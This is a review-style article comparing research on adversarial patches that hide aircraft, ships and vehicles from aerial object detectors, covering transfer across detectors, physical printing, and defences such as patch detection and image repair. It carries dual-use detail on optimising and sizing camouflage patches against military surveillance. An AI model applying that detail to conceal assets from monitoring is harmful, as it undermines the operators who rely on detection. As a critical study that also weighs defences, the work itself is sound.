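In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained a detector to look for the patches themselves. He took ten patterns from papers by Thys et al. and Adhikari et al. and pasted them onto 1,667 satellite images of aircraft. He explains in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that he varied their size and position at random to make the detector more robust. On 1,029 test images, the detector found the patches with an F1 score of 0.999.

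F1 combines precision P and recall R at a single threshold:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A precision of 87.5% and a recall of 70%, for example, give an F1 of 0.78. A score of 0.999 means that the patch finder raised almost no false alarms and missed almost no patches. But the test images contained the same ten patterns as the training images, so the result shows only that a program can recognise patterns it was trained on. That would be a problem for anyone who reused a published patch.

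Van Etten's second experiment is more informative on this point. He trained a detector for cars, vans, trucks and buses on VisDrone, whose images vary widely in height, angle and light. Its mean F1 was 0.55, with 0.72 for cars and 0.43 for trucks. He computed 24 patches, which he says covered between 12% and 30% of the object's area, varying their opacity, their permitted colours and the loss. The patches lowered the detector's mean F1 to 0.38. A patch finder trained on ten of the 24 patches and tested on all of them reached a mean F1 of 0.68.

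The table shows some of the full-colour patches he optimised to lower objectness. An opacity of 1 means none of the vehicle shows through the patch.

| Share of the object | Opacity | F1 for vehicles | F1 for the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 0.55 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

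Across all 24 patches, the drop in vehicle F1 correlated with patch size (0.83) and opacity (0.76). Van Etten ran no control with random patterns, so these correlations may partly reflect larger, more opaque patches covering more of the vehicle. In the table, the patches that hid vehicles best were also the easiest to find.

Van Etten concludes that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles they were meant to hide, based on average scores of 0.68 for patches and 0.55 for vehicles. This comparison somewhat favors the patch finder, because the vehicle detector had to tell vans from trucks and lost points when it confused them, whereas the patch finder seems to have needed only to detect a patch. For cars alone, the vehicle detector scored 0.72, which was higher than the average for patches.

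### A score for hiding both

A patch that reveals its own position also reveals the vehicle under it. Van Etten therefore gave each patch a combined score, the higher of its two F1 values:

combined score = max(F1 for vehicles, F1 for the patch)

A low score means that neither program works well. The patch in the table with a share of 0.25 and an opacity of 0.8 hides vehicles effectively, but it scores 0.87 because the patch finder locates it so easily. The smallest patch scores 0.55, the same as a bare vehicle, which has no patch to find. By this measure, 19 of the 24 patches were worse than no patch, one was equal, and four were better.

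The score favours small and translucent patches because the patch finder's result is higher than the vehicle detector's for nearly all the patches. Making such a patch fainter lowers the patch finder's result, while the vehicle detector's result can hardly rise above its value with no patch. A patch too faint to have any effect would therefore score a respectable 0.55.

Van Etten supports his preference for small, translucent patches with correlations with the combined score of −0.83 for size and −0.76 for opacity. But negative correlations would mean that large, opaque patches had the better scores. The values appear to be a mistake, because correlating size and opacity with vehicle F1 alone gives exactly the same numbers. Calculated from his tables, the correlations with the combined score are about 0.46 for size and −0.05 for opacity. Without the two patches that the patch finder missed,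 they are 0.81 and 0.44, so the other 22 patches support his advice on size well, but his advice on translucency less well.

The combined score also assumes that the opponent runs a patch finder trained on similar patches. If the opponent runs only a vehicle detector, only the F1 for vehicles matters, and the large opaque patches are best. An opponent who runs both programs may do better than the score indicates, because each can find vehicles that the other misses.

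### The two patches that escaped

In Van Etten's results, the patch finder scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two of the patches, which lowered the F1 for vehicles to 0.25 and 0.38. He describes both as black and white and suggests that they escaped detection mainly because they were very different from the colourful patches in the finder's training set.

His own tables make this doubtful. Two of the ten training patches are labelled "gray", and the finder scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on four other "gray" patches outside the training set. In three pairs of patches with the same size, opacity and loss, only one patch has "gray" in its label.

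| Share of the object | Opacity | Vehicles, colour | Vehicles, grey | Patch, colour | Patch, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Lack of colour made the patch harder to find in only one of the three pairs. Both patches in that pair have "tiny" in their names, as does the other patch that escaped detection. "Tiny" may refer to the number of pixels in the digital pattern, since it cannot refer to the area covered, which is among the larger ones. A pattern of a few large black and white blocks might look more like windows or shadows than like the other patches. But the tiny patch in full colour scored 0.80, so coarseness alone does not explain why a patch escapes detection either. A patch may need to be both coarse and grey. Van Etten's explanation could also still be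 right if the other patches labelled grey kept some colour.

The same pairs count against the 2020 conclusion that colour is important for hiding the object. In all three, the grey patch hid vehicles at least as well as the colourful one. The targets were different, and Van Etten computed each pattern only once, but the results suggest that contrast between light and dark can sometimes substitute for colour.

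### What a translucent patch would be

Van Etten made his patches translucent in software, by mixing each pixel of the patch with the pixel of the vehicle behind it:

m = α · p + (1 − α) · v

Here p is the patch's value, v is the vehicle's, m is the mixture's and α is the opacity. On a grey roof with a value of 0.5, a patch that ranges from 0 to 1 at an opacity of 0.4 produces values from 0.3 to 0.7. The mixture differs from the bare roof by α · (p − v), so an opacity of 0.4 reduces every difference between the patch and the roof to 40%.

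Van Etten does not say how to make such a patch. A tinted transparent film would behave differently, because light passes through the ink twice, on its way to the roof and on its way back. The ink can only remove light, so the film could darken a white car but not brighten a black one.

A sheet with many small openings would come closer to the formula, because from the air the camera would blend the print with the paint showing through the openings. The match would not be exact, since cameras average light and image files usually store values that are not proportional to it. Someone could also print the mixed colours on an opaque sheet, but that sheet would suit only one colour of paint and would hide any detail of the vehicle that a translucent patch lets through. A plain roof has no such detail, so a translucent patch there amounts to a patch with less contrast.

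### Limiting the visible difference

Lowering the opacity weakens the whole pattern equally, including the parts that matter to the detector. An optimisation can instead limit the total visible difference and keep contrast where it helps most. *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (Wise and Plested, 2022) does this with Lee and Kolter's attack on Faster R-CNN. Some steps of the optimisation make the patch more harmful to the detector, while others reduce its perceptual colour distance, which measures how different the patch looks from the part of the photograph it covers.

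They computed a separate patch for each of five ordinary photographs of aircraft. The table gives the main results and two trial runs in which they took fewer of the harmful steps.

| Patch | mAP | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0 |
| Plain white | 68.64% | 5,313 |
| Lee and Kolter's method | 7.27% | 4,347 |
| Limited colour distance, final version | 6.71% | 2,855 |
| Harmful step in every second iteration | 36.39% | 1,809 |
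| Harmful step in every fourth iteration | 67.56% | 854 |

The final version lowered the colour distance by a third and hid the aircraft as well as the unrestricted patch did. The unrestricted method evidently uses more contrast than it needs, because nothing in its loss discourages it. Lowering the colour distance further made the patch less effective. At a colour distance of 854, it was hardly better than a plain white square, though this trial was also only half as long as the final run.

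Wise and Plested call the final patch imperceptible, but their evidence is the colour distance and a visual comparison, and it is not obvious how noticeable a distance of 2,855 is to a person. The test was also easy for the attack, because the patch only had to work on the photograph it was made for and, in training, filled 20% to 30% of the cropped picture, far more than it would in a view from a drone.

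The patch was compared with the aircraft's own surface, which is practical because the patch travels with the aircraft and the paint stays the same. But matching the fuselage doesn't hide it, so the match helps mainly against someone who would notice a bright square while skimming a large image, or who would distrust a detector that missed a plane with a strange pattern on it.

### Patterns meant to look natural

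Other researchers match the patch to its surroundings. *CapGen* (2024) finds the most common colours in the background, then optimises only where each colour goes in the patch. The paper treats concealing the patch and fooling the detector as conflicting goals, since emphasising one weakens the other.

The size of that conflict is in dispute. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Kong, Liang and Ren, 2024) describes car-roof patches for drone images, produced by an image generator from a written description such as "desert, sand, camouflage". The description restricts the colours but leaves the texture fairly free. Kong and colleagues report that in digital tests their patches came within two points of mAP of an attack that ignored appearance. Earlier methods for natural-looking patches, developed on ground-level photographs, did not work as well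 in drone images. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because a small patch leaves too few possible patterns to choose from.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, also found such patches weak in aerial images. They used images of cars in New Zealand at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, on which Faster R-CNN had an AP of 98.3%. One method that draws its patches from a generator of realistic pictures lowered the AP to 89.2%, and another lowered it to 96.5%. The two studies are compatible if most of the weakness comes from restricting the patches' texture and little from restricting their colour, which would also fit the results of Wise and Plested.

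Shrestha and colleagues measured a larger drop in effectiveness. A 1.2-metre decal that could use any colours succeeded against their segmentation model in 4.2% of cases. When it had to consist of broad areas, use a limited palette and stay close to a chosen reference design, it succeeded in 0.1%. These rules cut the number of values that the optimisation could adjust from 196,608 to 378. The comparison covers only the two extremes, so it is unclear which rule caused the drop.

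Fang and colleagues obtained much stronger results by recolouring the whole vehicle. Their software makes a car resemble the ground around it or something typical of the scene, such as grass beside a motorway, while also lowering the detector's score. Faster R-CNN's AP fell to 22.9%. Part of this drop is probably ordinary camouflage, since a car that looks like a field is hard for any detector to find. A car painted to match one spot would stand out in another.

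Fang and colleagues asked people to judge the result, which few studies in this field do. Participants saw the output of three recolouring methods and chose the one that best matched the reference area. They chose the new method in 53.1% of cases when it copied the immediate surroundings and in 85.3% when it copied a typical feature of the scene. Participants judged resemblance, so the study did not measure how quickly a person searching an aerial photograph would find the car. The physical test used a projector and 3D-printed models, not painted vehicles.

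*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) also reports that practical, restricted textures hide vehicles less well than unrestricted ones. Recent work on clothing also restricts the patterns. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) match printed garments to military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow. A term in their loss raised the similarity to the background colours from 64% to 75%, but they give no attack success rate without that term, so its effect on the attack is unknown. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns that resemble woodland or desert camouflage. The colours are fixed, and the optimisation changes only the boundaries between them. These patterns reduced the detection of people in digital tests, but the paper does not claim that they would hide anyone from human observers.

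## Other detectors and other kinds of object: how far a patch carries over

A crew computes and prints its patch once, using a detector it has. The drone's operator may run a different detector, retrain it on new pictures or replace it. The crew also gets no sign of whether the patch worked, so it can't correct a bad choice. A patch's practical value therefore depends on how well it transfers to other detectors.

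Early claims that patches transfer between detectors were optimistic. In 2018, Liu and colleagues wrote that a DPatch trained on Faster R-CNN could also attack YOLO, and that one trained on YOLO could attack Faster R-CNN. But DPatch used pixel values that no image can hold, and the photographs were not aerial. The 2020 experiment on aircraft tested patches only against YOLOv2, so it could not show whether they transfer to other detectors.

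### Ten detectors and ten patches

Lian, Mei and colleagues tested transfer on aircraft in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), using ten detectors they trained on DOTA. Eight process the image in a single pass: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, five sizes of YOLOv5 (from n, the smallest, to x) and SSD. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which works in two stages, and a detector that uses a Swin Transformer, a network that weighs each part of an image against the parts around it. The team computed a patch against each detector and tried it on all ten, which gave ten white-box results and 90 transfer results.

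Their method, AP-PA, fits the patch to each aircraft:

side of the patch = √(r × w × h)

where w and h are the width and height of the aircraft's box and r is the share of the box that the patch should cover. For a box of 100 by 60 pixels and a share of 4%, the side is √240, or about 15 pixels.

AP-PA's loss is the mean objectness of all the detections left after the detector removes duplicate boxes, whereas the attack of Thys and colleagues used only the highest score. AP was lower under AP-PA than under their method on seven of the nine attacked detectors other than the Swin Transformer, usually by two to four points. AP-PA did worse on YOLOv5n and SSD.

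The abstract reports drops in AP of up to 87.86% in the white-box setting and 85.48% in the black-box setting. These are percentage points, measured on YOLOv2 from the 94.19% AP it kept with a patch of random noise. The white-box patch was made for YOLOv2 and the black-box patch for YOLOv5x. No other detector in the study was nearly as easy to fool. The table gives each detector's AP with patches on the aircraft, where 100% is its result on the clean images.

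| Detector under test | Noise patch | Its own patch | Median of the nine other patches | Weakest of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 14.3% | 66.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 88.6% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 78.5% | 84.7% |
| YOLOv5s | 95.2% | 63.6% | 73.1% | 85.3% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 91.6% |
| YOLOv5l | 96.7% | 72.1% | 78.8% | 89.5% |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 78.4% | 92.4% |
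| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 53.7% | 68.9% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 40.0% | 47.8% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 83.6% | 86.0% |

Across all 90 transfers, the patches lowered AP by a median of 21 points more than the noise patch did, or 18 points when YOLOv2 is excluded as a target. The weakest transfer was the YOLOv2 patch on the Swin Transformer, which lowered AP by only three points more than noise. AP cannot exceed recall, so an AP of 80% means the detector still found at least 80% of the aircraft it found without a patch.

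The median white-box drop was only 28 points, so knowing the detector helped less than one might expect. The choice of target detector mattered more, because almost any patch worked on YOLOv2 and none worked well on the larger versions of YOLOv5. The YOLOv3 patch was the best single choice. It lowered the other nine detectors by an average of 32 points, but still left the Swin Transformer with 82.8%.

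The ten detectors had all been trained on the same images, which probably makes transfer look easier than it would be against an unknown detector. Van Lier and colleagues trained YOLOv3 separately on daytime infrared, nighttime infrared and visible-light video of the same vehicles. Their faint full-image pattern lowered the mAP by 75% to 97% on the detector and sensor it was made for, but by only 2% to 42% on the others. The architecture stayed the same, but the weights and the kind of image changed. A conspicuous patch might transfer better, but nobody seems to have tested one in the same way.

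### Resolution and location

Lian and colleagues also computed each pattern at 150 by 150 pixels instead of 50 by 50. They concluded that resolution mattered only slightly in most cases and kept the smaller size, which they expected to lose less in printing. But some results changed substantially. With the YOLOv2 patch, Faster R-CNN's AP was 68.9% at the lower resolution and 14.6% at the higher. With the Swin Transformer's own patch, its AP rose from 73.6% to 86.5%.

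Some of these jumps may be due to chance, since each figure appears to come from a single run of the optimisation. A single entry in such a table is therefore weak evidence that a patch made for one detector works well against another. How hard each detector was to fool varied much less. No patch on the aircraft brought YOLOv5m, YOLOv5l, YOLOv5x or the Swin Transformer below 71% at either resolution.

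The software placed each off-aircraft patch above the aircraft in the picture, at a distance proportional to the height of the aircraft's bounding box. The typical transferred patch reduced detection more there than on the aircraft for seven of the ten detectors. It left the Swin Transformer with 63.1%, compared with 83.6% when the patch was on the aircraft. YOLOv2 was the main exception, with 54.8% compared with 14.3%.

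This result is surprising because the 2020 experiment found a patch beside the aircraft much weaker than one on top. The team ran no noise control for this position, reasoning that the patch covers no target. A patch above one parked aircraft could still cover part of its neighbour, although the random patch beside the aircraft in 2020 lowered the detector's score by only one point. In the same team's later test with scale models, patches in this position hardly affected Faster R-CNN, so the advantage may appear only when patches are pasted into images.

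### What a scale model can and cannot show

The first physical test of AP-PA was only partly physical, because the team pasted photographs of the printed patches onto aircraft in existing aerial images. Some scores dropped by the full 1.00, so the patterns still worked after being printed and photographed. The team then photographed model aircraft with patches from several angles and distances and reported that the attack worked on most of them. They showed example pictures but gave no detection rates.

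A scale model can reproduce the geometry of a flight. Shrestha and colleagues, who photographed printed decals on die-cast cars, give the relation:

length in pixels = f × L / d

where L is the object's length, d its distance and f the focal length in pixels. Dividing L and d by the same number changes nothing. At a scale of 1:400, a 35-metre airliner becomes a model 8.75 centimetres long, and a camera half a metre away stands in for a drone at 200 metres. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, the model is 525 pixels long in the picture. The same camera on a drone at 2,000 metres would record the airliner with about 52 pixels. To imitate that flight, the photographer would have to stand five metres from the model.

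A tabletop test with a scale model leaves out haze because the camera looks through much less air than it would in real aerial imaging. It also leaves out problems with large printed sheets, such as creases, wind, and glare from several square metres of ink. Printing errors also change scale, so a misplaced dot a tenth of a millimetre wide on the model corresponds to one four centimetres wide on the aircraft.

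A small series of photographs also gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. Shrestha and colleagues photographed each car with and without its decal from the same position, so that light and exposure matched, and recorded no successes. With no successes in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Their limit of 13.3% corresponds to 21 trials and does not rule out the 12.1% their simulation had predicted.

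### Optimising against several detectors at once

An attacker who doesn't know the detector can compute the patch against several. The loss becomes a weighted sum:

L(P) = w₁L₁(P) + w₂L₂(P) + … + w_K L_K(P)

where L₁ to L_K are the losses of K detectors for the same patch P. The hope is that a pattern which disturbs all of them exploits something they share, and will therefore disturb a detector outside the set as well.

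At every step the software runs each detector forwards and backwards, so the computing time grows roughly in proportion to K, the number of detectors. A patch took 30 hours in the 2020 experiment, so one trained against four similar detectors would take about 120 hours. The pattern also becomes a compromise, because a change of colour that lowers one detector's score may raise another's. If one detector's loss runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 10, weighting them equally will mostly optimise the patch against the second.

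*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, tested whether patterns that make frigates pass for civilian vessels carry over between networks that classify ships. It used greyscale photographs by ship enthusiasts, not aerial images. A pattern computed against one network fooled that network on five of six test images. It fooled a deeper network, trained on the same data as the first, on one of the six, and it fooled none of the networks trained on a wider range of ships.

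The team then computed a pattern against four networks of different depths. They also set an easier target, that each network be less than 25% confident that the ship was military. Each network classified at least two of the six frigates as civilian and at least one as military. The pattern's effect was more widespread, but it was not reliable against any of the networks. The team did not test it on a fifth network, so the result does not show whether it would transfer to an unknown one.

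*MVPatch* (2023) combined several versions of YOLO, all of them general detectors rather than aerial ones. On these detectors, its patch scored about 16% higher on transferability than an earlier natural-looking patch. Because they are all YOLO models, the score is a poor guide to how well the patch would work against Faster R-CNN or a transformer.

The roof decals of Shrestha and colleagues provide a better test because most of the models they were tried on were not used in the optimisation. The team optimised each decal against two models, the segmentation network SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, and divided both losses by the same vehicle area so that neither would dominate. The table gives the success rates. The two decals differ only in the colours the optimisation could use, and each of their figures is the average of three runs.

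| Model | Role | Unoptimised design | Decal, evenly spaced colours | Decal, measured printer colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | Used to compute the decals | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| RetinaNet | Used to compute the decals | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Unseen | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepLabv3 | Unseen | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | Unseen | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% |
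| Faster R-CNN | Unseen | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| YOLOv8n | Unseen | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

The decals worked far better on DeepLabv3, which the team had not used, than on either model they had used. They had almost no effect on SegFormer-B2, a larger relative of one of those two models. Similarity to the attacked network was therefore a poor predictor of success here, and the target's weakness again mattered more. The better decal also varied by model, with the printer's colours ahead by 12 points on DeepLabv3 and behind by 12 on CLIPSeg. An attacker who picks the pattern that works best on the detectors at hand may therefore pick the worse one for the detector in use.

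### Newer detectors

Even recent studies may attack old detectors. Woo and Lee used only YOLOv3 in 2026. Shrestha and colleagues' decals barely affected YOLOv8n, the newest YOLO in their study and the smallest version of a detector released in 2023. However, Sun and colleagues had considerable success against YOLOv8, and some against the transformer-based DETR, with patches made for each detector.

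CLIPSeg, also a segmentation model, is the only model in these tests that takes its target from a written prompt. With the prompt "a car", the unoptimised design alone made it stop detecting a third of the vehicles. With "a vehicle seen from above", it found none even in the clean images, so the team could not measure an attack. The prompt's wording can evidently affect detection more than a patch does. An operator could also run several prompts on the same picture, and a patch would have to defeat every prompt that works.

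Published tests of hiding patches are hard to find for prompted detectors that draw boxes and for detectors with oriented boxes, which turn with the object. The second gap is odd, because oriented boxes suit aerial images well. A ship 100 metres long and 15 wide, lying at 45 degrees, needs an upright box about 81 metres square and fills only 23% of it, whereas an oriented box would fit closely. Software that sets a patch's size from the upright box would produce a different size if it used an oriented box, so results for one kind of box can't be assumed to hold for the other.

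### Ships seen from above

In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) used only digital patches to attack ship detectors built on three sizes of YOLOv5. They used HRSC2016, a collection of 1,061 overhead images with 2,976 ships in ports and at sea. The table gives the attack success rates, with the white-box results on the diagonal.

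| Patch | Tested on YOLOv5m | Tested on YOLOv5s | Tested on YOLOv5n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 7.1% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| Made for YOLOv5m | 54.1% | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Made for YOLOv5s | 34.5% | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| Made for YOLOv5n | 31.3% | 41.9% | 58.0% |

The paper's table gives 49.9% for the YOLOv5m patch on YOLOv5n, but the gain reported in its text implies 39.7%. Either way, transferred patches worked in about 31% to 50% of cases, several times as often as random ones. The detectors are closely related and were trained on the same images, so this is an easy form of transfer.

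The method's new step is to darken, brighten or blur each ship, or add simulated rain to it, during the optimisation, while leaving the sea and harbour unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that altering the whole image causes detection errors unrelated to the patch, which disturb the optimisation. The white-box success rate on YOLOv5m was 42.0% with no such changes, 49.3% with changes to the whole image and 54.1% with changes to the ships alone. On the two smaller detectors, changing only the ships made a difference of about one percentage point or less.

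Liu and colleagues attribute the modest success to real ships being so large that a patch can't cover their important features. Size in metres can't be the whole reason, because their software scaled each patch to its ship. Shape may also contribute, since a square patch amidships leaves the distant bow and stern fully visible. In practice, size could also make a patch hard to fit on deck. The ratio of patch to ship was 0.12, and if that refers to length, a 120-metre frigate would need a sheet more than 14 metres wide, which is wider than much of its deck.

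### One pattern for several types and sizes

A crew with a mixed fleet would prefer one pattern for everything. In digital tests, AP-PA resizes one pattern for every aircraft, as the software of Lu and colleagues did. In the field, the same design would have to be printed in several sizes, because one sheet would not fit both a fighter and an airliner.

An attacker who can alter the image file can use a pattern that also works on vehicles it was not computed from. Van Lier and colleagues computed their full-image pattern from only two vehicles, an infantry fighting vehicle and a civilian SUV. On seven others, including a tank and a pickup truck, the pattern lowered mAP by an average of 97% in daytime infrared and 75% in visible light. In visible light, the reduction ranged from 55% for a wheeled armoured carrier to 96% for the pickup. Across distances, the average reduction was 89%, less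 than the median of more than 95% given in the abstract. But no printed patch has this pattern's coverage and resolution.

Shrestha and colleagues measured how much effectiveness a real patch design loses when all vehicles share one pattern. On 24 overhead views of vehicles, they compared two decals meant for all vehicles with decals computed separately for each view. Every decal was two metres wide, and the target network was SegFormer-B0. The last column gives the share of the vehicle's pixels that the network lost outside the decal.

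| Decal | Success rate | Vehicle lost away from the decal |
|---|---|---|
| One for all vehicles, printable | 41.7% | 3.0% |
| One for all vehicles, any colours | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| One per view, printable | 100% | 26.2% |
| One per view, any colours | 100% | 47.0% |

The decals made for single views caused the network to miss large parts of the vehicle outside the decal, while the shared ones had little effect beyond their own edges. A shared decal was nearly as limited on the vehicles used to compute it, so poor generalisation to new vehicles was not the main cause of this limit. Requiring one pattern to suit every vehicle, height and position seems to remove most of the long-range effect that makes small patches attractive. The single-view results are an upper limit, because the team tested each decal on the picture it was made for and left out the simulated printing.

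A patch can make an object easier to recognise. The same network often missed much of a box truck's plain roof. Placing a grey square on the roof improved the network's outline of the truck in 96% of the views, and the unoptimised design improved it in 98%. The optimised decal also improved the outline, but by less than the unoptimised design. Any object on a featureless surface may help a network that had too little visual detail to use, and this could also apply to flat-roofed buildings.

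### Buildings and other installations

Published tests of patches that hide buildings, fuel tanks or radar sites are hard to find, although Adhikari and colleagues named buildings among the assets that nets cover badly. DOTA's labelled images of harbours and bridges could be used for a test. A square patch covering 1% of a hall 60 metres by 40 would measure about five metres on each side, and a crew could lay it on the roof.

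Because an installation does not move, an attacker could photograph it from above and compute a pattern for that site alone. The single-view decals suggest that such a pattern might be much stronger than a general one, but it would still have to work in changing light, from other directions and on an unknown detector. An operator who already has a building's coordinates from earlier images can find it without a detector.

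## Defences: finding the patch, removing it, or making the detector harder to fool

An operator who expects patches can clean up the image before the detector processes it, train the detector to withstand patches, or check its output against other images and sensors. *IPG* (2025), a paper on training against patches, sorts the published defences into removal, robust training and certified methods, which come with a mathematical guarantee. Researchers have developed most of these defences on photographs of pedestrians and street scenes, and few teams have tested one on aerial images.

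### Finding a patch without knowing what it looks like

A program trained on known patches may miss new ones, as Van Etten's patch finder did with two grey patterns. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a method that needs no training or example patches. It relies on two properties they expect any patch to have.

The first is that a patch is unrelated to its surroundings. The software slides a small window over the image and calculates the mutual information between each window A and its neighbour B:

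I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the pixels in A, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. If a pixel in A is equally likely to be light or dark, H(A) is 1 bit. If B always matches A, knowing B removes all the uncertainty and the mutual information is 1 bit. If A and B are unrelated, the mutual information is zero.

The second property is a difference in image quality. The software compresses the picture again at several JPEG settings and measures how much each pixel changes. A region from another source tends to change by a different amount than the rest of the picture.

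The software averages the two resulting maps, discards the lowest 80% of the values and removes isolated specks. SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, divides the picture into regions with clean outlines. The software paints black any region at least half inside the marked area, then runs the detector on the result. Puzzlingly, the published formula uses the mutual information without inverting it, so as printed it would mark the windows that share the most with their neighbours. The paper does not explain this.

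In tests on 288 photographs containing people, the printable patch of Thys and colleagues lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 96.42% to 44.07%, and the defence PAD raised it to 85.84%. On unpatched photographs, PAD lowered the mAP only slightly, to 96.08%. PAD did worse against some patches designed to look natural. One lowered the mAP of YOLOv5s to 35.96%, and PAD raised it only to 42.01%.

PAD is harder to use on aerial images. A printed patch passes through the same camera and compression as the ground around it, and Jing and colleagues note that printed patches may differ less in quality from their surroundings. The step that removes specks could also erase the trace of a patch only a few pixels wide. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so one second of drone video at 25 frames per second would take more than 12 minutes to process.

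*ARMOR* tests PAD on the side-street images of Du and colleagues. In the example shown, PAD found only one of two roof patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had blacked out. The team suspects that the patches looked normal because they were smooth and the images contained distractions such as building sites. *ODDR* takes a related approach, treating patches as statistical outliers within the image, whether or not they look natural.

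### Why accurate location is not enough

Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared 11 defences, two of them certified, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, then pasted them onto people in two collections of ordinary photographs, producing 94,000 images. All the patches were white-box, made with full knowledge of the detector they targeted. Without a defence, the average AP for people was 30.74%. NutNet, which uses a generative model to spot unusual regions, raised it to 76.53%, PAD to 76.12% and NAPGuard, a trained patch detector, to 75.94%. The weakest of the nine uncertified defences reached 56.23%.

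The team also measured how well each defence located the patches, by the overlap (IoU) between the area it marked and the actual patch. The table gives results for two attacks, one with conspicuous patterns (T-SEA) and one with natural-looking ones (DM-NAP). SAC is a network trained to outline patches.

| Defence | Overlap, T-SEA | AP, T-SEA | Overlap, DM-NAP | AP, DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.6% | – | 71.2% |
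| NAPGuard | 77.2% | 79.2% | 35.0% | 74.0% |
| PAD | 23.9% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 84.6% |
| NutNet | 18.1% | 68.0% | 13.0% | 81.3% |
| SAC | 21.2% | 48.8% | 1.3% | 71.4% |

Of the four defences, NAPGuard located the natural-looking patches best but raised the AP by less than three points, while PAD and NutNet raised it by 10 to 13 points with less accurate masks. On the conspicuous patches, PAD's and SAC's masks overlapped the patches to a similar degree, but their AP differed by 25 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a defence should be judged by whether the detector finds the object again.

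The overlap measure explains part of this. Suppose a patch covers 100 pixels. A mask of 60 pixels inside it has an overlap of 60%, but the remaining 40 pixels of the pattern may still disturb the detector. A mask of 300 pixels that includes the whole patch has an overlap of only 33%, yet it removes the pattern completely. The larger mask works less well if the extra 200 pixels belong to the object, because it then hides more of the object from the detector. In tests with printed patches, PAD did worse than many other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches.

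A black mask can remove a patch's computed pattern, but it still leaves part of the object covered, such as an aircraft's wing root. The defences located larger patches more accurately, but the AP after masking was lower. This covering could severely limit masking on aircraft, since the large control patch in the 2020 experiment greatly reduced detection without any computed pattern.

Learned defences also depend heavily on their training examples. When Zheng and colleagues retrained three of them on their larger collection, average precision (AP) rose by a mean of 15 points. Against one type of patch absent from the training data, SAC improved from 4.17% to 71.29%, but Ad-YOLO improved only from 18.29% to 22.36%.

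### What false alarms cost

Patches are probably rare in surveillance footage, so even a patch finder with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a patch finder raises a false alarm on 0.1% of clean images and runs on 100,000 images, 20 of which contain a patch. The 99,980 clean images produce about 100 false alarms. If the patch finder also detects 19 of the 20 patches, the operator receives about 119 alarms, and about 16% of them are real.

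That may be acceptable, because a person can look through 119 images in an hour or so instead of searching all 100,000. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate has to be measured on ordinary footage of the kind the drone records. It can't be estimated from an F1 score measured on images full of patches, such as Van Etten's 0.999.

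A false alarm does more harm if the software acts on it without human review. A program that blacks out suspected patches could erase a real vehicle with an unusual roof, and the operator would not know. An alert leaves the image intact, so it seems the safer use of a patch finder when patches are rare.

### Repairing the picture from a drone

Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, tried to restore the image of the vehicle under the patch. They used VisDrone images and seven detectors that were small enough to run on a drone and trained to find cars, vans, trucks and buses. Each patch covered 20% of the vehicle's bounding box, a far larger share than in the 2020 aircraft experiment.

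The table shows the averages over the seven detectors. The attack success ratio is roughly the share of vehicles that a detector found without the patch and missed with it.

| Patch | AP, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | – | – |
| Plain grey | 0.28 | 53% | about 46% |
| Random colours | 0.27 | 55% | about 43% |
| Optimised | 0.13 | 84% | 59% |

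The repair program is a small autoencoder, a network that takes in an image and outputs a corrected one. The team trained it by pasting photographs of ordinary textures onto vehicles and rewarding it for reproducing the original pixels. The training used no adversarial patches and no information about the detectors, so an operator could change the detector without retraining the repair program. The repair program added about 4% to the processing time.

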